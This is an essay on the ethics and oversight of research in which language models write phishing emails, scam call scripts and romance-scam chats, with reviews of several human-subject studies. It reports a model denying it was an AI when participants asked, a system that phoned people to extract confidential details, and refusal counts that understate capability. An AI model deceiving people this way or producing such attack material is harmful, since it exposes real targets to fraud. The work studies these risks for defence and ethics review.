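# The ethics and review of research that uses language models to create social engineering attacks

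## What these evaluations produce and which research rules apply

Social engineering means deceiving people into doing something that harms them or their organisation. The most familiar form is phishing, in which someone sends a deceptive message in bulk, usually by email, hoping that some recipients will click a link, type in a password or send money. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one person. Vishing is deception by voice call. Criminals did all of this long before artificial intelligence, but good spear phishing took time because someone had to read up on the target and write the message. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do both in minutes, and it can keep a friendly chat going for weeks.

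Researchers in universities, AI companies and government institutes measure how well language models carry out social engineering. They have a model write phishing emails, call scripts or trust-building chats, and often test the results on human participants. This work creates two ethical problems that are easily confused. The researchers deceive people, or at least expose them to deception. They also hold attack material, meaning messages, scripts, target profiles, prompts or tools that would work just as well in a real fraud. The rules for research on people, which grew out of medicine, cover the treatment of participants in detail but barely address the attack material.

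### Why a refusal count is not enough

A provider, the company that makes or serves a language model, wants to know before release whether the model would make fraud cheaper or more convincing. Banks, email services and employers want to know what to prepare for. In the European Union, providers also have a legal reason to run these evaluations, because the AI Act requires those with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The part of the code that deals with these risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four: harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, interprets this to mean that providers must always assess these four, whatever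 other risks they identify.

The chapter defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers by persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. One scam email to one pensioner does not fit that definition well, but a model that lets a single fraudster write a personal message to every pensioner in a country probably does. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, will review the code at least every two years, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so the wording may change. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) names harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. The AI Office can now demand access to a model to evaluate it, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a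 law firm's briefing, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The simplest way to test a model is to send it a list of requests for fraudulent messages and count how many it refuses. A high count shows that the safeguards hold for those requests in that wording. It doesn't measure what the model can write when the safeguards fail, or whether anybody would believe the result. Suppose one model refuses 95 requests out of 100, but its five messages fool half their readers, while another refuses nothing and fools one reader in fifty. The refusal count makes the first model look far safer, but a patient criminal who can keep asking would prefer it because its messages are more convincing.

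For this reason, the European Commission's chapter separates tests of a model's safeguards from tests of its capabilities. Evaluators must check how well the safeguards work, including under attack. When they measure capabilities, they should have access, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find refusals that produce "artificially lowered capability estimates". They must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant criminals could.

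Even then they have only text. A panel of experts or a second model can grade how convincing it looks, but their grades only predict what readers would do. The chapter's appendix on evaluations requires "external validity", which roughly means that results should hold outside the test, but it does not require trials on people. Researchers and whoever reviews their work therefore have to decide whether the benefits of such trials outweigh the ethical problems.

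### The stages of a study

In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) analyze a deceptive act by who deceives whom, by what means, and to what end. In a phishing study, a researcher, or a model under the researcher's control, uses a false name or pretext to measure how a participant responds. A criminal can use the same means on the same person to steal. Xiao and colleagues repeat a 2008 warning from Jakobsson and co-authors that a study exactly like reality is itself an attempt at real fraud. This similarity is also why so much of what a realistic study produces would be useful to a criminal.

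A study of spear phishing usually begins with public information. The researchers, or a model with web search, look up each participant's employer, job, colleagues, publications and recent activities, and condense them into a target profile. (A study of mass phishing can skip this step.) Every fact in the profile may have been public already, but nobody had put them together. The researchers end up with a set of profiles and, if they automated the search, a tool that can profile anyone. The tool is more worrying than the profiles because it also works on people who weren't in the study.

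Next, the researchers write prompts for the model, feed in the profiles and collect the messages it generates. They often compare these with messages by human experts to see what the model adds. An attacker could reuse the messages, though an email that mentions last month's conference is soon out of date. The prompts stay useful for longer because they will produce new messages for new targets. If the researchers had to get past a model's safeguards, an attacker could also use their notes on how they did so.

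Delivery varies more than any other stage. In the most cautious studies, participants read the messages in an online survey or a mock inbox, which leaves little behind except the messages. At the other extreme, a field experiment tests people in their ordinary setting, such as their real inbox or their own phone. It needs sender addresses, a web page behind the link, and messages that spam filters let through. This setup would work for a real attack until someone takes it down, and the knowledge of which messages got past the filters remains afterward. Field delivery also involves the email service that carries the message, and sometimes a brand that the message imitates, without those companies' agreement.

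The researchers then record clicks, replies, attempts to enter a password, or participants' ratings of how far they trusted the message, depending on the design. The usual headline figure is the click rate, which can be calculated per recipient or per message. If 100 people each receive three messages and 30 of them click once, the click rate is 30 percent of recipients but 10 percent of messages. A fraudster learns little from a single overall percentage, but could use a table showing which pretext worked on which age group or profession to plan attacks. A file with names attached would identify people who fall for scams. The ethics guidelines of USENIX, an association that runs one of the main computer security conferences, use phishing to illustrate that insight into how and why people become vulnerable helps both defenders and adversaries. Security researchers call such knowledge dual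 use.

At the end of the study, the researchers tell participants what they did and why, often point out the signs of fraud in the message, and may let people withdraw their data. Many also ask what made a message believable or what gave it away. The answers can be used to teach people to spot fraud, but whoever writes the next batch of messages can also use them to fix the flaws participants noticed.

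Normal privacy practice is to delete or anonymise personal data when a study ends. In this kind of research, that removes the profiles and the names of those who clicked, but leaves the prompts, the search tool and the ranking of pretexts, which an attacker could use against other people.

### What participants know beforehand

Studies differ in what they tell people before the first message arrives, and there are three basic arrangements.

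In a disclosed study, participants are fully informed, meaning they know the study's aim and that the messages they see are simulated attacks. One example is a study in which volunteers sort a set of emails into honest and fraudulent ones.

In a study with an undisclosed purpose, people agree to take part, but the researchers withhold or misdescribe the true aim until afterwards. Someone might sign up for research on "how people handle email" and then receive a phishing message from the research team. Some researchers warn participants that they cannot reveal everything in advance. The purpose is still undisclosed, but the participant has accepted that something will be withheld, and American law gives that acceptance some weight.

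People who are not asked for consent, such as a university's staff, do not know that a study exists when the message arrives in their inboxes. They find out at the debriefing, if there is one.

### Belmont, Menlo and the Common Rule

American research ethics is based largely on the Belmont Report of 1979, which sets out three principles for biomedical and behavioural research. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and it is the basis for informed consent. Beneficence means minimising harm and weighing it against the possible benefits of the research. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits.

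The US Department of Homeland Security's *Menlo Report* (2012) applies these principles to computing research and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the four as a baseline for judging both research procedures and outputs. On that reading, the principles apply to a collection of phishing prompts as well as to a consent form.

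The principles can conflict, and they include no formula for deciding such cases. USENIX links beneficence to consequentialist ethics, which judges an act by its results, and respect for persons to deontological ethics, which starts from people's rights. A harmless study with an undisclosed purpose may do well on beneficence, since nobody loses anything and an employer learns how exposed its staff are. It may still do badly on respect for persons, because people had no chance to refuse to take part.

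The fourth principle matters more in this research than in most computing research because deceiving people by email can be a crime. In the United States, the broadest offence is wire fraud. In an earlier handbook on phishing, Jakobsson and Myers argued that researchers do not defraud people because they do not intend to benefit from taking advantage of them. Xiao and colleagues think the legal question is much more complicated and that researchers have little guidance on it.

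Belmont and Menlo are statements of principle. The binding American text is the Common Rule, a federal regulation that many departments share. Its current wording is in *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The rule covers research on people that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it often doesn't apply to a company that pays for its own tests of its own model. When the rule applies, an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, must approve the study unless an exemption fits.

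Whether the research rules apply depends on whether the study has a "human subject". The term means a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains and uses information through intervention or interaction with the person, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. Interaction includes any communication, and intervention includes manipulating someone's surroundings for research. A researcher who sends a simulated phishing email and logs whether the recipient clicks is studying a human subject, even if the two never meet and the recipient never finds out.

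Researchers must normally obtain informed consent from their subjects, and that includes explaining the purposes of the research. A fully informed study meets this requirement in the ordinary way. For the other two arrangements researchers need an exception. The main one is in section 46.116(f), which allows a board to grant a consent waiver, permission to study people without asking them first, or to approve a consent form that leaves something out. Either way the board must find, and put on record, that five conditions hold:

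1. The study poses no more than minimal risk to the participants.
2. Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver or the altered form.
3. If the study uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably use the same information with the identities removed.
4. The waiver or alteration will not harm the participants' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, participants receive further relevant information afterwards.

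Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than that of daily life or of routine examinations. Whether a study meets this definition depends heavily on whose daily life is used for comparison. UNMC's *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization*, a policy of the University of Nebraska Medical Center, uses the average person in the general population. This standard makes it easier to classify phishing research as minimal risk, since the average person with an email account already gets fraudulent messages and a harmless imitation seems to add little. But the definition also covers discomfort, and learning that one's own university sent the deceptive message may be more uncomfortable than deleting an ordinary scam.

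The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) points out that "practicably" refers to the difficulty of doing the research without the waiver, not the difficulty of getting consent. Researchers could easily email 500 employees to ask for consent. For a phishing study, the board has to decide whether the results would still be meaningful if those employees knew what was coming, which depends on how much a warning changes people's behaviour. The fifth condition is the legal basis for debriefing, though "whenever appropriate" gives the board some room to omit it.

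The rule treats the two exceptions unequally. A full waiver removes the whole duty to seek consent, but a board that approves an altered form of consent must keep the general requirements in place. One of these is that people receive the information a reasonable person would want before deciding, which might well include the fact that the researchers plan to trick them. A study that asks for consent while hiding its purpose must therefore meet a requirement that does not apply to a study with a full waiver.

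Studies with an undisclosed purpose can sometimes qualify for an exemption. The eCFR text exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with consenting adults, which are brief, harmless and painless procedures that have no lasting effect and that the researcher has no reason to think people will find offensive or embarrassing. Research that deceives participants qualifies only if they agree beforehand to being unaware of, or misled about, its nature or purposes. The general warning in some consent forms can be used to get this agreement. It is still doubtful that a phishing test qualifies, because many people find it embarrassing to fall for one.

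### Studies without participants

Suppose a team asks a model to write 1,000 phishing emails to the staff of invented companies and has a second program score each email for persuasiveness. Nobody receives the emails, and nobody collects information about a living person. The study has no human subjects as the Common Rule defines them, so the rule doesn't require an ethics board to approve it. The team ends up with 1,000 phishing emails, the prompts that produced them, and a program that picks out the most persuasive ones.

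Replacing the invented staff with real people who have public web pages probably makes no difference. The rule protects private information, meaning behaviour that people reasonably expect to go unobserved, or details they gave for a specific purpose and reasonably expect to stay out of public view. A staff page fits neither description, and a separate exemption covers secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available. But the definition of a human subject also applies when researchers *generate* identifiable private information, and a model that infers someone's illness or debts from harmless posts may be doing that. The text does not settle whether such an inference counts, but federal agencies must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" at least every four years and assess which analytic technologies produce it.

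If the team later wants to send some of the emails to volunteers, a board must first approve the change, but the attack material will already exist by then.

A board that does review the study weighs risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. Under the rule, it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge (the regulation's example is an effect on public policy). Fraud by a stranger who downloads the published prompts looks like a long-range effect too, though a board could argue that releasing a ready-made tool has more immediate effects than the drafters had in mind.

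Davis and colleagues consider a wider group of people. They define a stakeholder as anyone the research can affect, including people who have no contact with it, and they observe that a study of a dataset can expose users who were never involved in the study. This definition includes the future targets of those 1,000 emails. It also includes the adversaries who might send them, whom the guide lists among the indirect stakeholders of security research.

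## The case for testing people who have not been told the purpose

Most fraud works only while the target doesn't recognise it as fraud. Researchers who hide the purpose of a study want to measure people in the same state of ignorance. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Criminals do not warn their targets.
2. People who expect a simulated attack behave differently from people who don't, so a disclosed study gives the wrong figures.
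3. Employers, providers and governments need the right figures to decide how much protection to pay for.
4. A simulated attack does participants little harm, and a debriefing makes up for most of it.

The points about criminals, warnings and figures show only that hiding the purpose is useful. The argument that it is also permissible depends on the claim about harm and on the assumption that a harmless study would not violate anyone's right to refuse.

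### The argument and the waiver conditions

The premises do not neatly match the Common Rule's five conditions for a consent waiver.

Almost everyone has heard general warnings about fraud, such as those from their bank, but nobody warns them about the particular message a criminal sends. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes an experiment on anti-phishing training inside a company, where employees were in much the same position. They generally knew that their employer might send them simulated phishing, but the researchers did not tell them about the study. A realistic study can therefore include a general warning, and a board may ask researchers why theirs does not.

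One condition for waiving consent is that researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver. The claim that people behave differently when warned supports meeting this condition. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, the researchers "posit" that people who know about the observation or the possible deception will adjust their behaviour, and they obtained a waiver. Their assumption is reasonable, but they did not test it, and the case for a waiver depends on how much behaviour changes. If a warning halves the click rate, the case is strong, but if it lowers the rate by two percentage points, the researchers could ask for consent. UNMC does not generally accept inconvenience or cost as a reason not to ask.

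*Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), a paper on the ethics of experiments with automated accounts, bases an objection on the same premise. Researchers deceive people because they expect that people would act differently if they knew the truth, so the deception deliberately bypasses participants' own choice. This puts two of the waiver conditions in conflict, because the more a warning would change what people do, the easier it is to show that the study needs concealment but the harder it is to show that concealment leaves participants' rights intact.

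None of the five conditions concerns the need for accurate figures, so a study that poses more than minimal risk cannot get a waiver, even if defenders would learn a lot from it.

The case therefore depends mostly on the claim about harm, which bears on minimal risk, rights and welfare, and debriefing. The company experiment did well on these. Failing a simulated attack had no consequences for most employees, though the researchers required one group to take training after two failures. At the end they emailed everyone a detailed explanation and gave them 60 days to opt out. Opting out removes someone's data from the study, but they still had no chance to refuse beforehand.

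Spear phishing studies easily meet the remaining condition, on identifiable information, because nobody can tailor a message to an anonymous person. Meeting it does not justify keeping the names after researchers have sent the messages.

### 101 people who expected marketing emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment whose participants were not told its purpose. The experiment mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced, so the results are out of date, but the consent design is still worth examining.

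Heiding and colleagues recruited people through flyers on and around university campuses and through university mailing lists, and offered a $5 gift card or a $5 donation to charity. At sign-up, participants gave their affiliation and field of work. The briefing told them that the researchers would use this information to send "targeted marketing emails". It did not mention phishing or that the researchers would record who clicked a link. The researchers considered the deception necessary because either disclosure would have made participants suspicious and skewed the results.

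They assigned 101 people at random to four groups of about 25 and sent each person one type of email.

| Email | Click rate (share of recipients) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email, slightly adapted (control) | 12% |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| Personal email by the AI tool, fully automated | 54% |
| Personal email by the AI tool, with human corrections | 56% |

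For the two AI groups, the tool compiled a profile of each participant from the web, and a model used it to write the email. People who clicked the link were taken to a survey that asked why they had clicked. Those who didn't click received similar questions about a week later. In the debriefing, the researchers explained phishing at length and gave advice on reducing one's digital footprint. They believe everyone benefited from taking part.

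Only the ethics board at the lead author's institution reviewed the study, because nobody at the other institutions handled identifiable data. The paper records the board's approval but not its reasons.

With groups this small, a single person moves the click rate by about four percentage points. The large gap between the control email and the others is unlikely to be chance, but either the AI or the experts could be considerably more effective than the other despite their near-identical results. Also, 41 of the 101 people neither clicked nor claimed their reward within a week. Some may never have seen the email, in which case the click rate among people who read it was higher.

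Heiding and colleagues also used the click rates to estimate what a phisher could earn, and their estimate shows how much can depend on measuring those rates accurately. They assume one minute of work per automated email, a payoff of $136 per successful fraud, and a 2.35 percent chance that a click leads to a payoff. At a click rate of 54 percent, the phisher takes in about $103 an hour. Subtracting $3 for running costs and about $35 for the average American wage the phisher forgoes leaves a profit of roughly $66. If the true click rate were half as high, the profit would fall to about $14, and if it were a third as high, the phisher would make a loss.

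However, the 2.35 percent comes from legitimate online marketing, because the researchers found no credible figure for fraud. The phisher loses $11 an hour with their low estimate of 0.6 percent and makes $310 an hour with their high estimate of 7.9 percent. Even a click rate that was wrong by half would affect the result less than this uncertainty does. The argument for measuring true click rates is stronger when an employer wants to know how many of its own staff would click than when the click rate is one input to a calculation full of guesses.

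### Did they consent to being profiled and deceived?

An obvious objection is that these people agreed only to receive marketing, not to let software profile them, and certainly not to be tricked.

Defenders of the study can reasonably reply that real marketing emails are often tailored with data about the recipient and that companies routinely record who clicks, so anyone who signs up for targeted marketing should expect both. The tool read only public pages, the link led to a harmless survey, and everyone soon learned the truth.

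This reply works best for the click tracking, which the researchers left out but did not lie about. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* cites surveys in which researchers and participants in economics found omissions more acceptable than outright falsehoods. But Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* treats withholding information about the real purpose or procedures as a type of deception, and applies the same guidance to omissions and falsehoods.

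The reply is weaker on the profiling. The briefing mentioned the background information that participants had supplied, but the tool used that information to find much more. Heiding and colleagues share the concern of another researcher, Ploug, that AI can combine public data on a large scale and make sensitive predictions that were previously impossible. But they think such profiling is hard to prevent without cutting AI off from the internet. That may be right about criminals, but the researchers could have told participants that they would search the web for information about them. This would have fitted the marketing story without revealing anything about phishing. In about 4 percent of cases, the tool found the wrong person and so collected information about someone who had not signed up for the study.

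The reply does not justify the deception at all, because "targeted marketing" was itself the false description, and people do not consent to being deceived by agreeing to something else. The participants consented to receiving some tailored emails. Everything beyond that has to be justified under the board's power to waive or alter consent. An altered consent form must still tell people what a reasonable person would want to know. Read strictly, that requirement would rule out nearly every study with an undisclosed purpose.

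Amy Davis, writing on the blog of PRIMR, an American research ethics association, lists the further condition that researchers must not use deception to win people's cooperation. Heiding and colleagues deceived participants to avoid making them suspicious, but the deception may also have helped recruitment, because someone who would refuse a phishing test might agree to receive a few marketing emails for $5.

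In the paper's appendix, Heiding and colleagues write that their automated attacks work by "hijacking participants' mental heuristics", and that AI-enhanced phishing violates the European AI Act's rules against subliminal manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. That is surely an overstatement for an email offering a research collaboration, but if it were accurate, it would be hard to call the study minimal risk.

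### A week of chat with an undisclosed AI

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers chat with someone for weeks or months, become a friend or lover, and then steer the person into a fake investment. After interviewing 145 insiders and five victims, the researchers wanted to know whether a language model could build the trust that the fraud depends on.

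The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 entered the main study. Ten of those 32 withdrew, leaving 22 who finished. The researchers described the project as a study of how people form relationships online. They asked each participant to exchange text messages with two people for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each.

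One of the "people" was a language model, which denied being an AI when participants asked, and the other was a member of the university with six hours of training. Both followed a hidden agenda based on scammers' playbooks, so participants were wrong about the human partner too.

On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 percent of participants (about ten people) and the humans with 18 percent (about four). Participants also reported more trust in the AI. But the two partners recommended different apps on different pretexts, so the apps may explain part of the gap. Gressel and colleagues also acknowledge that the human partners were far less practised than real scammers.

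The ethics board approved the deception on four grounds:

1. The risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, where people can't be sure who their partner is.
2. Telling participants beforehand would have defeated the scientific purpose.
3. No feasible alternative avoided deception.
4. Participants received an immediate debriefing, with the option to delete their data.

The comparison with everyday messaging is the most doubtful, because few people who chat with strangers online receive a week of devoted attention planned from a fraudster's manual. One participant said after the reveal, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". Gressel and colleagues kept the study to seven days to limit the ethical risks of emotional attachment and deception.

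The researchers also took precautions that people don't usually take when texting. They screened volunteers for severe distress, excluded links and media from the chats, and kept the conversations platonic. Software scanned the messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant reviewed them twice a day. In a moderately worrying case, the team would have paused both chats and phoned the participant the same day to offer withdrawal. In a severe case, it would have ended the session and referred the person to counselling. Neither response was needed. The researchers recorded no adverse events, and attribute all ten withdrawals to a lack of time or interest.

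One could take these precautions as a sign that the risk was more than minimal. A defender could fairly answer that a board should judge the study as the researchers will run it, precautions included. But the approval then depends on the monitoring, so a team that copied the deception without the monitoring could not rely on this precedent.

The claim that disclosure would have spoiled the study has better support. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, and they may be right, but people who knew from the start would probably have spent the week trying to work out which partner was the AI.

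Whether a less deceptive design is feasible depends on the research question. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda* (2026) told participants that they would chat with an AI that mimics human behaviour. It withheld only the chatbot's conversational strategies, which were revealed step by step in an interview before a full debriefing. Such a study can show how people respond to a chatbot designed to steer them, but not whether an AI passes for a human.

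None of the four grounds corresponds to the American condition on participants' rights and welfare. The board may not have had to consider that condition, since none of the researchers' universities is in the United States.

### Agreeing beforehand to be deceived

Gressel and colleagues call their design "authorized deception" and describe an ethics board authorising it. In research ethics, the term usually means that the participants themselves authorise the deception. Davis explains this with placebo trials, in which patients know they have an even chance of getting the drug or a dummy pill and agree not to know which.

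Participants in the romance study consented knowing that the researchers could not disclose some elements in advance. This was only partial consent to deception, because they had not agreed to be told anything false. The researchers falsely told them that both partners were people.

An American advisory committee has considered when such an agreement can exempt a study from a board's review. Its advice, published by the US health department (HHS, 2017), covers brief and benign behavioural interventions. In one example, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey, knowing that they will learn certain aspects of the research only at the end. The researchers are secretly varying the tipping policy, and the committee would exempt the study. In another, students use a simulated dating app, knowing that the researchers are withholding some of the goals and methods. A member of the research team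 poses as a prospective date and rejects them. The committee would not exempt this study, because many students would feel shame or humiliation, both at the rejection and at the debriefing. The committee also says that an exempt intervention should take no more than a few hours on a single day. By these standards, a week of simulated friendship needs a board's review even if everyone has agreed to some deception.

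Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, came closer to authorised deception in the usual sense. They built ViKing, a system that makes scam calls with a language model and a synthetic voice, and tested it on 240 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They admitted only people who had already told Prolific they were willing to take part in studies involving deception. Participants then read and accepted the terms of this study. The pay was £12 an hour for a session of about 15 minutes.

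Each participant played a secretary at an invented company and received a file of fictional details, some of them confidential, such as a password and a social security number. ViKing then phoned them three times. Two of the calls were innocent, and in the third the system tried to obtain a confidential detail. The participants did not know the purpose of the calls or that the callers were machines. They learned that the callers were machines partway through the questionnaires after the calls, and the researchers debriefed them fully at the end.

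Figueiredo and colleagues ran four groups of 60, one after another, with increasingly explicit warnings. In the group told only to act professionally, 77 percent gave away the confidential detail. The researchers told the last group that phone fraudsters had already targeted the company, and 33 percent still gave it away. Warnings evidently change behaviour, but a real employer might give these warnings, and no group knew the study's purpose, so the drop does not show what full disclosure would have done.

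The design has two advantages over the marketing story. No participant could lose anything real, and everyone had already agreed that they might be deceived. Agreeing earlier matters because researchers often object that a warning on the consent form would bias people. In *Deceiving subjects*, an article about how ethics boards handle deception, researchers at the University of Utah raise this objection to a standard sentence telling participants that they don't know everything about a study. A preference that people set earlier on a website should arouse less suspicion than a warning they read just before the phone rings.

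The drawback of role-play is that people may guard an imaginary company's password less carefully than their own, or more carefully because they want to play the part well. Figueiredo and colleagues warn that their results do not carry over directly to the real world. People who volunteer for deceptive studies may also differ from those who don't. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* describes how participants recruited online can leave by closing the browser window, and then miss the debriefing and the chance to withdraw their data.

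### Three criteria for justified deception

Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, described an impasse between ethicists, who regarded deception as unacceptable, and researchers, who regarded it as necessary for certain work. He proposed to resolve it by setting out the specific conditions under which it is tolerable. Xiao and colleagues do this for computer security. They draw on the American waiver conditions, on the Belmont and Menlo reports and on past controversies, and arrive at three criteria:

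- Researchers use the least deceptive means, and no less deceptive method is feasible or effective.
- The value of the study warrants the deception.
- Bystanders face little or no harm, violation of their rights or injustice.

Xiao and colleagues hold that deception is never justified if bystanders would suffer significant harm. They also treat a study's value as necessary but not sufficient to justify deception, so a trivial study does not justify it even if it goes perfectly.

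The demand for the least deceptive means applies most strongly to the studies above, but how strongly depends on the research question. A team that wants to know what share of people would click in ordinary life will find it difficult to avoid hiding its purpose. Heiding and colleagues' central finding, however, was a comparison showing that AI emails did about as well as those of human experts. If a warning lowered both click rates by the same proportion, a study that disclosed its purpose would find the same thing without deceiving anyone. A team that hides its purpose should therefore explain why it needs the absolute click rate.

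ViKing does well on this criterion because its designers gave up realism to reduce the deception. The romance study had to conceal the AI to answer its question, but it is less clear that participants also had to believe the human partner was sincere.

All three studies probably did only slight harm to bystanders, such as the stranger whom Heiding and colleagues' tool profiled by mistake and the university whose name the human experts borrowed for their email.

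### Ethical research that may be illegal

A study can meet all these criteria and still break the law. Xiao and colleagues quote an earlier paper as saying that "[o]ccasionally research may be illegal but still ethical", and they advise researchers to treat legality and ethics as separate questions. They report that many academics ignore the legal risk or assume that the ethics board has dealt with it.

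Under the American wire fraud statute, a prosecutor must prove four things:

1. The defendant deceived someone about something material.
2. The defendant intended to defraud.
3. The scheme used interstate wire, radio or television communication, which in practice includes most email.
4. If successful, the scheme would have cost the victim money or property.

A phishing study involves deception and email almost by definition, so a researcher's defence would rest on intent and property. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, a click led only to a survey, and it is hard to see what the participant lost. A study that collected working passwords from a company's staff would be harder to defend, because the Supreme Court has held that confidential business information can count as property. It did so in *Carpenter v. United States*, a 1987 case about a journalist who leaked news stories to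 investors before publication. Xiao and colleagues conclude that making no money is not a sufficient defence for researchers.

Court rulings on undercover journalists lend some support to testing people without telling them the purpose. In *Desnick v. ABC*, a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim against reporters partly because their only scheme was to expose bad practices. The comparison with phishing research is imperfect, because an employee who clicks on a convincing email has done nothing that the public needs to know about.

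Xiao and colleagues write that consent from the target removes most of the legal risk, but that obtaining it by deception is likely to cause more trouble. This counts against a briefing that promises marketing emails and in favour of the ViKing design. They also advise researchers to avoid obtaining anything of value. In a phishing study, that could mean using a web page that records an attempt to type a password without storing the password.

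Law and ethics are hard to separate completely because respect for law is itself one of the Menlo Report's principles. As Xiao and colleagues read it, the report asks researchers to make a diligent effort to stay within the law, be as transparent as possible and accept responsibility if something goes wrong, but does not expect them to be legal experts. Researchers could thus satisfy the principle and still turn out to have broken a statute whose scope the courts have never settled. A tenured professor can perhaps accept that risk, but a graduate student on the same team who is in the country on a visa might have to leave if found guilty of fraud.

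## The case for testing only informed people, or no people

Those who would test only informed people argue that a study can violate someone's right to refuse even if it does no harm. The case for hiding a study's purpose assumes the opposite. Those who object can appeal to the philosopher Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. A volunteer who knowingly rates phishing emails has decided to help the researchers. When researchers trick someone, they use that person's ignorance without giving them that choice. This objection applies even if the participant feels no distress, so a low risk and a good debriefing do not answer it.

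Researchers have sometimes given up realism to avoid deceiving people. In *Abusing Phone Numbers and Cross-Application Features for Crafting Targeted Attacks* (2015), a team studying phishing through messaging apps decided against a real-world test because they would have had to trick people into giving their phone numbers. They thought this conflicted with respect for persons and cited an earlier study whose participants were furious when they learned of the attacks. The team had volunteers play a role online instead.

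Other researchers have treated such anger as a reason to conceal more. The post *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?*, on the blog of the San Diego internet research group CAIDA, calls this reasoning self-defeating, because people who will be upset to learn that researchers deceived them probably would not have agreed to be deceived.

### Whether distrust spreads

Deception may also harm other teams' research in a way that no single ethics board sees. People who have been deceived in one study may distrust the next, even if it is honest, so each team that deceives participants reduces the trust that other teams need.

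Most of the evidence concerns employers. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), researchers tested a company's staff without consent or debriefing, and they concede that such experiments can create distrust towards the company. *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, by Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues, reviews reports of shame and mistrust of IT departments. It also covers the public outcry at Tribune Publishing's simulated phishing email, which promised staff bonuses after years of layoffs and wage cuts. Researchers can provoke the same reaction, as a University of Zurich team did by testing AI-written arguments on Reddit users without telling them.

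Schwab and colleagues also ran an experiment on consent in July 2023, asking 793 people in the United Kingdom to imagine that their employer was planning a phishing test. Each person read one of 16 versions of the plan and rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 10. Participants seemed to care about consent, but more about what would happen to employees who failed the test. Obtaining consent beforehand raised the rating by 0.90 points, while dismissing employees who clicked lowered it by 3.37 and calling them in for an interview lowered it by 1.64.

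The experiment gives less support to the idea that distrust changes behaviour. Participants also said how likely they would be to click on a link they had recognised as their employer's test, and a lack of consent made no detectable difference. Only 11 gave protest as a reason for clicking. However, participants were answering about an imaginary employer, and none of them had been deceived in the experiment.

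### 180 people who knew the emails were fake

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brigham Young University, is a good recent example supporting the claim that researchers can learn a lot without deception. The study examined whether phishing emails become more convincing as a language model receives more information about the target's work.

The researchers recruited working adults in the United States through Prolific. Of the 257 people who started, 180 remained after the researchers removed unfinished and unusable responses. Each participant typed in their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's first name, and a short description of a project they shared. The survey software passed some of these details to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which wrote two emails at each of four levels of personal detail. Participants read their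 eight emails in random order, rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100, and chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. The model failed to return four emails, which left 1,436 ratings.

| Information given to the model | Average convincingness | Share of emails for which participants chose to open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
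| Level 2: also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Level 3: also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Level 4: also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Francia and colleagues estimate that each extra level added 2.40 points of convincingness and raised the odds of choosing to open the link by 28 percent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so someone who would open the link in 32 percent of Level 1 emails would open it in about 38 percent of Level 2 emails.

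The 28 percent also comes from a model that assumes each step up in level has the same effect. When the researchers compared each level with Level 1 separately, only Level 4, the highest, clearly increased the intention to click, with odds 2.29 times as high. The data therefore fit either a steady increase across the levels or a jump at Level 4.

The responses of people who did not choose the link may matter more to an employer. About half of these responses were to investigate at every level. The share who would report the email fell from 37 percent at Level 1 to 28 percent at Level 4, while the share who would delete it rose from 14 to 20 percent. Deleting a phishing email protects the recipient, but the security team never hears about it and can't warn anyone else.

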